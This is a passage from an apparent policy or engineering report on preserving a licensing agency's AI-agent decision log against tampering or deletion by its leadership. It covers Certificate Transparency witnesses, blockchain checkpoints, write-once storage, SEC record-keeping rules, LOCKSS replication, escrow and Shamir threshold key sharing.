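In June 2021 a single bit changed in the Certificate Transparency log Yeti 2022, probably because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray. Ayer's monitoring service recomputed the root hash from 65,569,149 entries and got a different result from the published checkpoint (Ayer, 2021, *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*). The operator could not repair the log because it had already signed a root that included the wrong hash. Ayer checked the operator's explanation by flipping each bit of the correct hash in turn, and one result matched the published tree. Website visitors noticed nothing because certificates carry receipts from more than one log.

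The licensing agency has only one log, so it has no such reserve. After a fault like this, it would have to close the log, open a new one and have witnesses countersign the last good checkpoint along with an explanation. A dishonest head could use the same procedure to discard an inconvenient log, so tests like Ayer's are important.

In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer later counted 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which ended the log's operation. Six logs issued receipts for certificates they never added, five added certificates late, five were down for several days, and four published conflicting checkpoints. In one of those four cases, the operator had reused a real log's key for a test log. In another, a database recovery went wrong. The other two logs failed together when their operator connected a test system to live data. Attackers compromised one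 log, but Ayer attributes none of the failures to deliberate fraud by an operator. Two conflicting checkpoints from the licensing agency would therefore prove that something had gone wrong, but not that anyone intended it.

Browser makers enforce the rules by refusing to accept new receipts from a failed log. Google's Chrome team runs a monitor that checks logs for availability, missing certificates and consistency, and the team tries to respond to incidents within 24 hours, according to *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025). Outsiders still find problems first. In July 2025 Cloudflare withdrew a group of new logs after Ayer noticed missing data in one of them (thread, *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*). Nobody has power over a government agency comparable to what browser makers have over logs, unless a law or a court grants it.

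### How far anyone checked for split views

A log operator working with a dishonest authority could issue a receipt for a false certificate and leave the certificate out of the version of the log that monitors see. A browser could detect this by asking the log for an inclusion proof, but the request would tell the operator which website the user was visiting. Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues explain in *SoK* (2022), a survey of possible remedies, that this is why most browsers don't ask. Four years later, Treitz found that no major browser made this check itself.

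Chrome checks a sample instead. In *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*, its engineers told Lehmkuhl (2024) that it audits one in 10,000 connections, so most users contribute few audits or none. The sampling has caught certificates missing from logs, but one engineer, Joe DeBlasio, said it was not an effective tool against a targeted attack.

Treitz's formal analysis finds that basic Certificate Transparency can identify whoever is responsible for a false certificate only if the log operator is honest. Auditing receipts can remove that assumption, but the gossip scheme he analyzed cannot. His proof concerns the auditing protocol, which Chrome applies to only a tiny share of connections. Ayer's list includes no deliberate split views, but this is therefore weak evidence that none occurred. Outsiders have checked very large Certificate Transparency logs for years and caught accidents, but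 that doesn't show they would catch a government that deceives one person.

### Timestamps, blockchains and named witnesses

In 1991 Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking timestamps in a chain, so that even the timestamping service could not later insert a document with an old date. *Mandato* applies this linking to agent decisions and has an outside service timestamp its checkpoints. Its planned version would use a provider with "qualified" status under European Union law, and the law would then presume that the checkpoints are intact. This would help a successor in court. But an ordinary timestamping service does not compare a checkpoint with earlier ones, so it would stamp both of the outgoing head's logs. Publishing each checkpoint in a newspaper makes a second version harder to hide, because readers everywhere can find the same notice.

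*Agent Flight Recorder* publishes its checkpoints on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. It puts every 100 entries into a Merkle tree and combines the tree's root, M_t, with the previous published hash:

R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_(t−1))

The software then sends the 32-byte result and a pointer to the previous one to a small program on the blockchain. The contents of the entries stay with the owner. A missing batch breaks the sequence of pointers. Every hundredth entry takes about 30 milliseconds to record, far longer than the rest, because the software also builds the tree and signs a transaction. In a replay of 38 real actions by a programming agent, the full system added about 14 microseconds to a typical entry.

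The team measured the computing work of 100 transactions on a test network and projected the fees. 100,000 entries would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain but $2.30 on a network built on top of it. Actual fees would vary with the price of the currency and the demand for space.

A published hash proves that the owner had committed to a batch by a certain time and has not changed it since. It does not prove that every action reached the recorder, that the entries are true or that anyone still has them. The paper argues that only a blockchain lets the parties avoid agreeing on an intermediary beforehand. But they still have to know which account belongs to the agency. Otherwise, the outgoing head could publish each version from a different account. If they know the account, the design treats the earlier of two conflicting hashes as valid and the later one as evidence of misconduct.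 The team did not test its system against timestamps or witnesses.

Named witnesses are cheap to use, but few operate yet. IPng Networks, a small network operator, runs some as a courtesy, including a test server with support promised until December 2029, according to its *Certificate Transparency*. Google runs trial witnesses and is still preparing one for full service, according to Transparency.dev. Transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network* acknowledges that another network, ArmoredWitness, depends on one team's reputation, and calls for more independent operators. The developer of the tool that Help Net Security describes plans to fund it by selling a witness service, which could make the witness dependent on the companies it checks.

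| Method | Cost | Durability | Independence | Who has to keep paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamping service | Low | Someone has to keep the timestamps | One provider, which the owner chooses | The agency |
| Newspaper notice | The price of a notice, so daily at most | Libraries hold copies | A government may pressure the publisher | The agency |
| Public blockchain | About $20 a year for hourly checkpoints on the cheaper network, $60,000 on Ethereum | Old hashes remain while the blockchain runs | No single owner, though one operator may run the cheaper network | The agency, for new hashes only |
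| Named witnesses | Often free at present | Someone has to keep the checkpoints if a witness closes | Depends on who runs them | Each witness or its sponsor |

If a witness goes out of business, its checkpoints may be lost. Even well-funded certificate logs are temporary. Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, announced that it would shut down its 2025 logs once their period ended. The operator of another log left a downloadable archive (*Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*, 2026). At these prices, the licensing agency can use several named witnesses to check continuity and a blockchain to preserve the checkpoints if those witnesses disappear.

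### How many entries remain exposed

The figures below show how many entries are not yet covered by an outside checkpoint at each interval, assuming 1,000 entries a day. The fees are calculated from the projections in *Agent Flight Recorder*.

| Interval | Entries exposed by the end of it | Yearly fee, cheaper network | Yearly fee, Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 1,000 | $0.84 | $2,500 |
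| One hour | 42 | $20 | $60,000 |
| Ten minutes | 7 | $121 | $362,000 |

Mih adds the time a witness takes to respond. If that is five minutes, an hourly schedule exposes about 45 entries.

These are averages, and agents can work in bursts. They could issue all 40 refusals within a few minutes, and an administrator could then rewrite them all before the next hourly checkpoint. The agency should therefore also publish a checkpoint after a fixed number of entries, such as ten.

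The figure of 42 covers what a new head can change on arrival, but not what the outgoing head could have changed over three months. Every entry can be altered until the next checkpoint, so someone who acts before each hourly checkpoint can falsify any of them. Witnesses protect the March refusals from a head who starts to worry about them in May, but the agency needs a second writer to guard against a head who falsifies entries at once.

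The agency can shrink the gap further by making each decision wait for its countersignatures. Ayer similarly recommends that certificate logs not return a receipt until they have stored a signed checkpoint that covers the certificate. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the next generation of website certificates, goes further. Each authority would keep its own log, as the licensing agency does, and browsers would normally require an inclusion proof and signatures from outside witnesses before accepting a new certificate. Chrome already requires participants in its tests to run a server that copies and countersigns other participants' logs.

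If the law treated refusal letters the same way, the agency could not issue a valid one without first adding its entry to the witnessed log. The head could still falsify the stated reason, but if the head later deleted the refusal, the applicant would still have proof that it had existed. Waiting a few minutes for signatures would do little harm to licence decisions, but the rule would not suit an agent that has to act within seconds.

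### When the owner stops publishing

Suppose the new head takes over on 1 June and orders staff to stop sending checkpoints. The witnesses still hold the midnight checkpoint, so the first 92,000 entries remain protected. Later entries are no safer than those in a log without witnesses. After three days without checkpoints, the new head could rewrite 3,000 entries and then resume sending them to the witnesses.

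Mih's draft requires an owner who publishes checkpoints to tell every witness the longest interval it will leave between them. If the agency has promised one an hour, each witness can detect a missed checkpoint within about an hour. The agency can't blame the gap on idle agents, because the format allows a new checkpoint with the same number of entries as the last. If the new head starts a fresh log under another name, witnesses can still see that the old log has stopped producing checkpoints.

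A gap in checkpoints does not by itself show wrongdoing, since certificate logs have gone down for days without any sign of fraud. Other records can help rule out explanations. If the mail gateway delivered 60 refusal letters during the three days, the agents were working, and the agency has to explain why it let them continue without checkpoints. If every witness reports the same gap, a fault at one witness cannot be the cause.

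A checkpoint that conflicts with an earlier one is much stronger evidence, because the agency has signed it. Mih requires a witness that checks continuity to refuse such a checkpoint and treat it as evidence that someone altered the log, not as an error to retry. A hostile head who understands this will prefer to send no checkpoint, so the agency's rules should also set a consequence for missing checkpoints, such as suspending the agents' permission to refuse licences.

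Someone outside the agency also has to receive the alarm when a checkpoint is missed. *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that an owner can deliberately delay publication and that only an outside watcher would notice. An alert sent to the agency head who ordered the delay would achieve nothing, so witnesses should publish notices of missed checkpoints. Cloudflare's experience suggests also naming a person whose job is to read those notices.

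## Copies and escrow that keep the contents from being deleted

Suppose the outgoing head of the licensing agency deletes the entire log on the night of 31 May. The witnesses still hold the midnight checkpoint, which proves that 92,000 entries existed, but nobody can recover the list of 40 names from it.

JPMorgan caused a similar loss by accident. According to a database at NYU Law, the bank deleted about 47 million messages from January to April 2018, held in some 8,700 mailboxes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) therefore knew roughly how many messages were missing and when people had sent them, but the bank could not produce documents that investigators wanted in eight SEC investigations and four others. The SEC called the effect on those cases "unknown – and unknowable", according to Financial Planning's *JPMorgan mistakenly deleted 47 million records, SEC alleges*. JPMorgan's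 brokerage arm settled the SEC's case over the deletion in June 2023, and JPMorgan paid $4 million.

### Write-once storage and its weak points

Write-once storage accepts new data but refuses to change or delete what it already holds. It used to mean optical discs, which age badly. *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* (Baker, Shah and colleagues) cites studies in which CD-ROMs sold as lasting up to 100 years often lasted only two to five. Today write-once storage is usually a rule that a cloud provider's software enforces on ordinary disks, and SEC (2022) confirms that software alone can satisfy its write-once requirement.

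AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two strengths of lock in Amazon's cloud service. In compliance mode, no user, not even the account's most powerful one, can delete or overwrite a locked file before a set date, or make that date earlier. In governance mode, users with a special permission can do both. A legal hold has no end date, but anyone with the right permission can remove it. Since the head of the agency can order staff to use their permissions, only compliance mode is much help. Microsoft offers a similar lock for periods of one day to 400 years. Each policy starts unlocked for testing, and an administrator can shorten or delete it until someone locks it.

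Compliance mode still leaves several ways to delete the log. Deleting the Amazon account also deletes the locked files, so someone other than the agency should own the account. The provider could also bypass the lock, because it runs the software that enforces it.

A new leader could also get the log deleted by not paying for its storage or by ignoring the provider's letters. Microsoft warns that if a customer's bill goes unpaid, the contract's ordinary data-retention terms apply despite the lock. Baker and colleagues describe a customer of the photo service Ofoto who lost all her pictures because she had not bought anything within the required interval, and the warnings went to an old email address.

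The person who sets the lock also chooses how long it lasts. On Amazon's service, a date set for one file overrides the default for the storage area, so a technician could store the March refusals with a lock of one day. The agency can set a minimum period, but an outsider should also check the dates.

If the storage looks empty, a successor should look for older versions of the files. On Amazon's storage service, an ordinary delete command appears to succeed even on a locked file, but it only adds a marker that hides the file and leaves the locked version in place.

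Amazon also offers a lock without a fixed end date, which suits a handover. The file stays locked until someone releases a hold, and then for a further period chosen in advance. If that period is three years, a head who releases the hold on 31 May can't delete the March entries for three more years.

### SEC Rule 17a-4 as a precedent

Since 1948 the SEC has required securities brokers to keep records that might incriminate them. The current rule, eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires a broker to keep its daily record of trades for six years and its business communications for three, with both easily accessible for the first two years. It must keep its charter and minute books for as long as it or any successor company exists. A broker that leaves the business must still keep its records until their retention periods end.

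Several of the rules for brokers that store records electronically would suit an agent log. The broker must have a backup system or equivalent redundancy, and software that automatically verifies that records are stored completely and accurately. The broker must also be able to produce any record immediately when a regulator asks. A named person must promise the regulators in writing to download the records for them if the broker fails to do so.

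The rule also covers a change of control. A cloud company that owns the servers can promise the SEC not to obstruct regulators or a court-appointed trustee liquidating the broker. Like the agency's successor, the trustee needs records that the previous management kept on someone else's machines.

In October 2022 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to keep electronic records exclusively in write-once form. They may now instead use an audit-trail system, which logs every change and deletion and can recreate the original record. Brokers had argued that write-once systems were expensive and held only static snapshots, and that regulators usually took records from the brokers' everyday systems anyway. The SEC acknowledged this but said its staff ask for the write-once copy when they suspect that someone has altered a record.

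That exception matters most at a hostile handover. The SEC considers the audit trail equally protective because it can be tested by checking whether the broker can produce the original. This is reasonable if the audit trail works as intended, but the broker's own system writes it, so it has the same weakness as a log that the harness writes.

The SEC also changed who can make the written promise. Brokers used to need an outside party with its own access to their records. After brokers complained that this access exposed them to leaks and cyberattacks, the SEC proposed replacing the outside party with a senior officer. The company NCC Group argued in its comments on the proposal that independent access gives brokers a reason to cooperate from the start. The final rule allows either arrangement, and brokers had to comply by 3 May 2023, according to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping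 Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023).

An internal officer may be enough for a broker, because the SEC can punish the firm from outside. At the licensing agency, that officer would work for the head who ordered the refusals, so only the outside party would be useful. Even among brokers, the rule has not prevented large losses of records. JPMorgan was subject to it when it deleted the 47 million messages, and NBC Chicago reports that the firm agreed in 2021 to pay $125 million for failing to preserve other messages.

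### Copies that check each other

Librarians have long protected documents by keeping many copies in many places. LOCKSS, short for "Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe", is a program from Stanford University that applies this method to digital journals. About 50 libraries had been testing it since 1999 when Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2003), in *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS*, published an improved design. With further details from *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System*, a check works roughly as follows:

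1. About every three months, a library's computer picks a random sample of the other libraries that hold the same material and sends them a new random number.
2. Each of them hashes that number together with its own copy and returns the result. Because the number is new, a library that has lost its copy can't reuse an old answer.
3. If the answers overwhelmingly match the first library's copy, nothing happens.
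4. If they overwhelmingly disagree with it, for example in 80% of cases, the first library fetches a replacement from one of the libraries that disagreed.
5. If the vote is split, the software alerts the staff.

The designers made the process slow so that an attacker cannot speed up the damage. In their simulations, an attacker seized a third of the computers at once and then kept attacking for years. The continued attack raised the chance that a reader would see a damaged copy by at most a further 3.5%.

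American libraries use LOCKSS for government publications too. Congress began sending government documents to libraries around the country in 1813, which made it hard to alter every copy of a document. Websites lack that protection, and in *Stanford helps to digitally preserve mountains of documents* (2010), the librarian James Jacobs warns that the more digital material is centralized, "the easier it is to change things without anybody knowing". LOCKSS's *Digital Federal Depository Library Program* describes a network that copies publications from govinfo, a government website, to many separate locations so that it can detect and repair alterations. Libraries and the Internet Archive have also copied federal websites around the end of each presidential term since 2008.

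These rescues depend on the government publishing the material. The Government Publishing Office says it explicitly allows LOCKSS to copy govinfo, the site it runs. The licensing agency's log names applicants, so nobody outside the agency can copy it this way. The agency has to send the copies out itself, so someone has to set up the transfers before a leader has reason to stop them.

LOCKSS relies on votes partly because publishers didn't sign their journal articles, so a library could compare its copy only with other libraries' copies. An agent log has an advantage here because a custodian, meaning a person or institution that holds a copy of the record, can compare its copy of the agency's log with a countersigned checkpoint. Even if three of four custodians have altered copies, they can still use the checkpoint to identify the intact one.

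### The chance of losing every copy

Suppose four custodians each hold a copy, and each copy has a 0.3 chance of being destroyed. If these events are independent, the chance of losing all four is 0.3⁴ = 0.0081, or about one in 123.

Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that a single order reaches all four custodians and destroys every copy. The chance of total loss becomes:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0081 ≈ 0.107

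This is 13 times as high, and almost all of it comes from the single order. The figures are invented, but the same calculation shows which improvements help.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing every copy |
|---|---|
| Four independent copies | 0.008 |
| Four copies that one order can reach | 0.107 |
| Ten copies that one order can reach | 0.100 |
| Two independent copies | 0.090 |
| Four copies that one order can reach, plus a fifth that it can't | 0.032 |

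Adding one copy beyond the reach of the deletion order cuts the risk by more than two-thirds, while adding six within its reach cuts it by less than one percentage point. Two independently controlled copies are safer than ten controlled by the same authority.

Baker and colleagues reach the same conclusion about ordinary failures, such as broken disks. In their simplified model, the average time until every copy is lost is

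T = M × (αM / R)^(r − 1)

M is the average time between faults in one copy, R is the time it takes to repair a fault, and r is the number of copies. The factor α is 1 if faults are independent, and it shrinks the more a fault in one copy raises the chance of faults in the others. For the example disk, M is 1.4 million hours and R is 20 minutes. Each extra copy multiplies the average survival time by 4.2 million if faults are independent, but only by about ten at the strongest dependence between faults considered.

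The formula assumes that custodians notice every fault immediately. For a pair of disks that nobody checks for hidden damage, Baker and colleagues estimate a 79% chance of losing the data within 50 years. Checking three times a year reduces this to 0.8%, or 7.8% if the faults are moderately correlated. An escrowed log that nobody reads for years therefore needs regular checks even if nobody attacks it.

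It is easy to overlook causes that can destroy every copy at once. Baker and colleagues list a single administration in charge of all the copies, a single encryption key for all of them and dependence on a single organization. On 11 September 2001 an attack destroyed a data centre in New York, and its backup across the river took over correctly. But staff could not reach the backup site through the chaos in the streets, and it eventually failed.

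Four copies in four regions of one cloud account protect the licensing agency against a fire, but not against deletion by its own administrator. Copies at a national library and a national court have different administrators, but one finance ministry may pay for both. For each pair of copies, the agency should ask who can log in to both, who can give orders to both custodians and who pays both.

Extra copies also increase the risk of a leak. If each of four custodians has a 5% chance of leaking the 40 names, the chance that at least one does is about 19%. The agency should therefore encrypt the entries before sending them out.

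### How escrow works

In escrow, a third party holds something and releases it only under agreed conditions. Software companies have used escrow for decades. A customer that depends on a supplier's program may require the supplier to deposit the source code with a neutral company, which gives it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program.

Escrow terms must be stricter for a log than for source code. Six-month-old source code may still be useful, but a log deposit that is one day old at the handover lacks the last day's entries. Software escrow also assumes a known and trusted recipient, whereas the next head of the agency may want the names in the log to punish people.

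For the licensing agency, the procedure could work as follows:

1. Every hour, after the witnesses have countersigned a checkpoint, the agency sends the escrow holder the new entries it covers.
2. The escrow holder gets the checkpoint directly from the witnesses. It recomputes the root hash from all the entries it has and compares the two.
3. If they match, it publishes a signed receipt with the number of entries, the root hash and the time.
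4. If a deposit is late or doesn't match, it publishes a notice within two hours.
5. Every three months, someone from outside both organizations restores the deposit on a clean computer and tries to read it.

The deposit should also include an index and a description of the file format. Baker and colleagues describe a large technology company that closed a research laboratory and sent its projects to another laboratory on tape. By the time researchers wanted the data, nobody could tell what was on which tape. The SEC used to let brokers put their file formats, source code and documentation in escrow. It dropped this option in 2022, so brokers must now provide this information themselves when a regulator asks.

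#### Deposits that contain nothing useful

If the agency encrypts entries before depositing them, it has to compute the log's hashes from the encrypted versions so that the escrow holder can check the deposit without reading it. But the agency could then deposit random noise, publish a checkpoint of that noise and pass every check. The people who can decrypt the log therefore have to open a sample from time to time.

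A random sample would expose a deposit that was mostly noise, but probably not one in which only the 40 refusals were unreadable. If the inspectors opened 100 of the 92,000 entries, they would have about a 4% chance of finding at least one of the 40. The inspectors would do much better to start from the 640 refusal letters that the mail gateway delivered in March. If they picked 50 of those at random and demanded the matching entries, they would have more than a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 40.

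#### When the escrow holder should release the log

| Condition for release | How the escrow holder confirms it | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| A court orders it | It receives the order | The government delays the case with appeals, or controls the court |
| A new head takes office | An official notice of appointment | The new head wants the names of the 40 applicants |
| No valid deposit arrives for seven days | Its own receipts and the witnesses' notices | Someone causes an outage to force a release |
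| The agency loses its own copy | A request from the agency and an outside inspection | The head invents a loss to find out what has survived |
| A fixed date arrives | The calendar | A guilty leader simply waits |

Conditions that depend on judgement, such as "serious misconduct", tend to cause disputes. An escrow holder that receives conflicting demands from the old head and the new one will probably do nothing until a court decides, which may take years. The contract should therefore name the court, set deadlines and forbid deletion while the dispute lasts.

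The custodian should also release only copies of the deposit. The SEC's traditional form of promise requires an outside company that holds a broker's records to acknowledge that they belong to the broker and to surrender them promptly on request. That makes sense when the SEC supervises the broker, but a similar clause in a contract with the licensing agency would let the outgoing head take back the deposit on 30 May. The agency should be able to get copies but not to withdraw the deposit, shorten its term or cancel the contract without notice to the other custodians.

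#### When the escrow holder gives in

A supplier with an interest in the log could buy the escrow company, or a government could threaten its licence. The company could then delete the deposit and keep issuing receipts by copying the size and hash from the witnesses' latest checkpoint.

The random numbers that LOCKSS uses can expose this. Another custodian sends the escrow holder a new random number and asks for a hash of that number and the full deposit. The custodian then computes the same hash from its own copy and compares the two. An escrow holder that kept only the old hashes can't give the right answer. A correct answer shows that the holder can still get the data, but not that it would release the data when the time came. No contract can guarantee that, so the agency needs at least one more custodian that the same buyer or government can't reach.

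### Keeping hashes longer than contents

The agency has good reasons to delete contents eventually. The entries contain personal data about thousands of applicants, and each year they are kept gives thieves and vengeful leaders more time to get hold of them. Hashes carry much less risk, so Sardianos and colleagues recommend keeping hashes for years and contents for less time. They also warn that a dishonest party can wait until the contents are deleted, and they consider the European Union's six-month minimum for some AI logs short compared with how long lawsuits take.

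Hashes are small enough to keep for decades. A year of hourly checkpoint hashes takes up about 280 kilobytes. The agency should also keep the hash of every entry, which adds about 12 megabytes a year. Without the entry hashes, someone who finds an old copy of entry 11,406 can check it against a checkpoint only if they also have its inclusion proof. When the agency deletes an entry, it should also delete the random data it added before hashing, so that nobody can use the hash to confirm a guess about the entry's contents.

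Suppose the contents expire after six months but the hashes survive. A later head who forges an instruction dated 12 March can't match it to any of that day's 1,000 hashes. This protects the civil servant whose name is on the forgery, although the forger can still claim the order never went through the log. If a genuine copy turns up in someone's private files, the hashes can also be used to confirm that it is unchanged.

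But the successor can't learn from the hashes which entries were refusals, who ordered them or whether there were 40. The successor has to rely on whatever copies other people happened to keep. The agency could make it more likely that copies survive by sending each applicant their own entry along with the decision, including the random data needed to check it. It would have to hash each part of the entry separately, so that it could leave out the other 39 names. The applicants would then hold copies that would be hard to delete with a single order.

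The retention period for the contents should depend on when the leader leaves office as well as the date of the entry. A six-month period would preserve the March refusals until 12 September, which gives a successor who arrives on 1 June just over three months. If the same head had stayed for another year, the contents would have expired before the successor arrived. The SEC's rule ties some retention periods to events, such as requiring a broker to keep its compliance manuals until three years after it stops using them. The agency could keep instructions, approvals and refusals until several years after the responsible head leaves, and delete routine document requests much sooner.

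## Splitting the decryption key among several holders

If the licensing agency encrypts its log before sending out copies, a custodian who leaks a file reveals nothing about the 40 applicants. But if the only key is on a server in the agency head's office, a hostile head can erase it and make all four custodians' copies unreadable at once. The custodians' regular checks would still pass, because they only compare encrypted data.

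Engineers also destroy keys deliberately, to delete data lawfully when they can't reach every backup. The agency could use a separate pair of public and private keys for each month and destroy March's private key when the retention period for March ends. That would make the March entries unreadable on every custodian's disks without affecting April's. As with a forward-secure log's old keys, though, nobody can prove that the key is gone.

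One accident or act of sabotage can destroy a single well-guarded key, but every extra copy gives a thief or traitor another chance to steal it. Shamir (1979) describes this dilemma in *How to Share a Secret*. He starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock up documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys, whereas in Shamir's solution each scientist holds a single number.

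### How Shamir's scheme works

In a threshold scheme, a dealer divides a secret into n shares. Any k of the holders can recover the secret together, and k − 1 of them learn nothing about it. Shamir's version relies on the fact that two points determine a line, three points determine a parabola, and so on. To require three holders, the dealer encodes the secret in a parabola and gives each holder one point on it.

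Suppose the secret is 7 and there are five holders. The dealer picks two random numbers, here 3 and 5, and forms

f(x) = 7 + 3x + 5x² (mod 17)

where "mod 17" means dividing by 17 and keeping only the remainder.

| Holder | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 + 3 + 5 = 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 7 + 6 + 20 = 33 | 16 |
| 3 | 7 + 9 + 45 = 61 | 10 |
| 4 | 7 + 12 + 80 = 99 | 14 |
| 5 | 7 + 15 + 125 = 147 | 11 |

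The dealer hands out the shares and erases everything else. Later, holders 1, 2 and 3 recover the secret:

3·15 − 3·16 + 10 = 7

The multipliers 3, −3 and 1 work for every parabola because they cancel the x and x² terms and leave the constant, which is the secret, unchanged. The x terms add up to 3·1 − 3·2 + 3 = 0, the x² terms add up to 3·1 − 3·4 + 9 = 0, and the constant is multiplied by 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Other groups of three holders need other multipliers. For holders 1, 3 and 5, the multipliers are 4, 3 and 11, and 4·15 + 3·10 + 11·11 = 211, which has a remainder of 7 when divided by 17.

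Suppose only holders 1 and 2 cooperate. They can work out that the secret equals the third holder's share minus 3. If that share is 10, the secret is 7; if it is 11, the secret is 8; and so on, with the 17 possible shares giving 17 different secrets. Because the dealer chose the coefficients 3 and 5 at random, all 17 secrets are equally likely, so the two holders know no more than a stranger. Unlike with most cryptography, more computing power would not help them.

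A real system replaces 17 with a prime number larger than the key, and each share is about as long as the key. The agency would split only the private key, not the log. Shamir recommends setting n = 2k − 1, for example by requiring three of five shares. The holders can then recover the key after losing any two shares, and a thief who steals two of the remaining three still learns nothing about the key.

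### Dishonest dealers and departing holders

Shamir's scheme assumes an honest dealer. If the dealer is one of the agency's technicians, the outgoing head could order the technician to give three of the holders random numbers, and those holders might not find out until a successor asks them to decrypt something.

Verifiable secret sharing lets each holder check a share when it arrives. In Paul Feldman's 1987 version, the dealer also disguises the secret and the two random numbers by using them as exponents of a fixed number, and publishes the resulting powers. For the example above, the fixed number can be 64, with every result reduced to its remainder after division by 103. The powers 64⁷, 64³ and 64⁵ are then 34, 9 and 93. Holder 2, whose share is 16, calculates 64¹⁶ and compares it with 34 × 9² × 93⁴. Both come to 66, whereas a false share would not match. The results match because the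 exponents on the right add up to 7 + 3·2 + 5·4 = 33, and powers of 64 repeat every 17 steps, so 33 counts as 16.

With numbers this small, anyone could work back from 34 to 7 by trying all 17 powers, but real systems use numbers far too large for that. In some encryption systems, the first published value is also the public key that the agency uses to encrypt entries, so the holders can confirm that their shares will open the log.

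The test can't show that the dealer erased the key, so having no dealer is safer. Each of the five holders picks a random secret, sends shares of it to the others, and then adds up the shares received. The sums are valid shares of a key that nobody has ever seen.

Holders also change jobs. If holder 3 retires and keeps a copy of the old share of 10, the agency can't take it back. Shamir notes that a share disappears only when its holder makes it inaccessible even to himself. His remedy is to move everyone to a new curve with the same secret. The holders can do this jointly by adding a random curve that is zero at x = 0, such as 2x + 4x². The five shares become 4, 2, 1, 1 and 2, and the first three still give 3·4 − 3·2 + 1 = 7. But if someone combines holder 1's old share of 15 with the new shares of holders 2 and 3, the result is 6 instead of 7.

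Old shares still work with each other, so if two other holders don't erase theirs, they and the retired holder can recover the key. Refreshing also comes too late if three shares from the same curve have already leaked.

### Decrypting without rebuilding the key

Shamir imagined a company whose cheque-signing machine would accept any three executives' cards, rebuild the signing key, sign the cheque and then destroy the key. Whoever controls such a machine can copy the key while it exists. If a new head's technicians ran a similar machine for decrypting the agent's records, they could copy the key during a request to see one refusal and use it to read every entry from March.

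In threshold decryption, the holders never bring their shares together. In one common method, every encrypted entry comes with its own number R, and the key to that entry is R⁷ if the shared secret is 7. Holders 1, 2 and 3 each raise R to the power of their own share and send back R¹⁵, R¹⁶ and R¹⁰. The reader combines these with the same multipliers as before:

(R¹⁵)³ × (R¹⁶)⁻³ × R¹⁰ = R⁷

The reader can now open only that entry, because other entries have different values of R. The holders could open the 640 refusals from March for an auditor and leave the other 30,000 or so entries closed. Each holder could also keep a list of the requests they answered, so a new head who wanted the names of opposition supporters would have to ask the holders for them and leave a record.

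### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a hostile leader captures each of five holders with probability 0.2, whether by threats, bribery or replacement. If the holders are independent, the chance that the leader captures at least three and can read the record is

10·0.2³·0.8² + 5·0.2⁴·0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

A guilty leader would rather have the captured holders refuse to cooperate. Suppose each holder also has a 0.1 chance of being unavailable for another reason, such as death or a lost device, so that each is unavailable with probability 0.3 in all. The record stays locked if at least three are unavailable:

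10·0.3³·0.7² + 5·0.3⁴·0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16

The same calculation for other thresholds shows how one danger grows as the other shrinks.

| Shares needed | Chance that captured holders can read the record | Chance that the record stays locked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 (everyone has the full key) | 0.67 | 0.002 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.058 | 0.16 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.007 | 0.47 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.0003 | 0.83 |
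| 3 of 7 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 4 of 7 | 0.033 | 0.13 |

Requiring four of seven shares instead of three of five reduces both risks, but it means finding two more independent holders. Storing the shares carefully may be easier. If no holder lost a share by accident, the chance that a three-of-five record stays locked would fall from 0.16 to 0.058.

Like the figures for copies, these depend heavily on the holders' risks being independent. Suppose three of the five owe their posts to the same minister, so a leader who controls the minister captures all three. Each holder's risk is still 0.2, but the chance that captured holders can read the record rises from 0.058 to 0.20, and the chance that it stays locked rises from 0.16 to about 0.24. Shamir describes a deliberate version of this arrangement, in which a company's president holds three shares and can sign alone. The agency could create one by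 accident when it chooses the holders. Identical software on all five holders' computers would also link their risks, since a single flaw could expose or destroy every share.

### A lost key and a filmed ceremony

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main professional body for cryptographers, could not decrypt the result of its own election in 2025. Members had voted online for about a month to fill seven posts. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and the voting system needed all three parts. One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his. In a statement reproduced in *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025), the association called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" that made it technically impossible to obtain the result.

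The association had required all three parts so that no two trustees could secretly decrypt votes. It announced the failure on 21 November and started a new vote immediately. According to heise online's *WTF*, it will now accept two parts out of three and give trustees a written procedure for looking after their keys. NDTV reports that Yung resigned as a trustee and that Michel Abdalla replaced him. If each trustee has a 10% chance of losing a key, the chance of failure is 27% when all three parts are needed and about 3% when two are enough. However, under the new rule two dishonest trustees could read the votes.

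The licensing agency cannot repeat the events of March the way the IACR could repeat its vote, so it should test the shares long before anyone needs them, for example by having the holders jointly decrypt a dummy entry every three months. With threshold decryption, such a test does not expose the key.

The regular key ceremony for the internet's domain name system, which translates names into network addresses, serves as a model. ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet names, manages the single root key that protects the signatures at the top of the system. Slides by Filip describe two sites, in Virginia and near Los Angeles, each with seven outside volunteers assigned as "crypto officers". At least three officers attend each ceremony, and seven other volunteers hold shares for recovery. The four ceremonies a year alternate between the sites, and the equipment and credentials are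 kept in safes and deposit boxes behind several layers of locked rooms.

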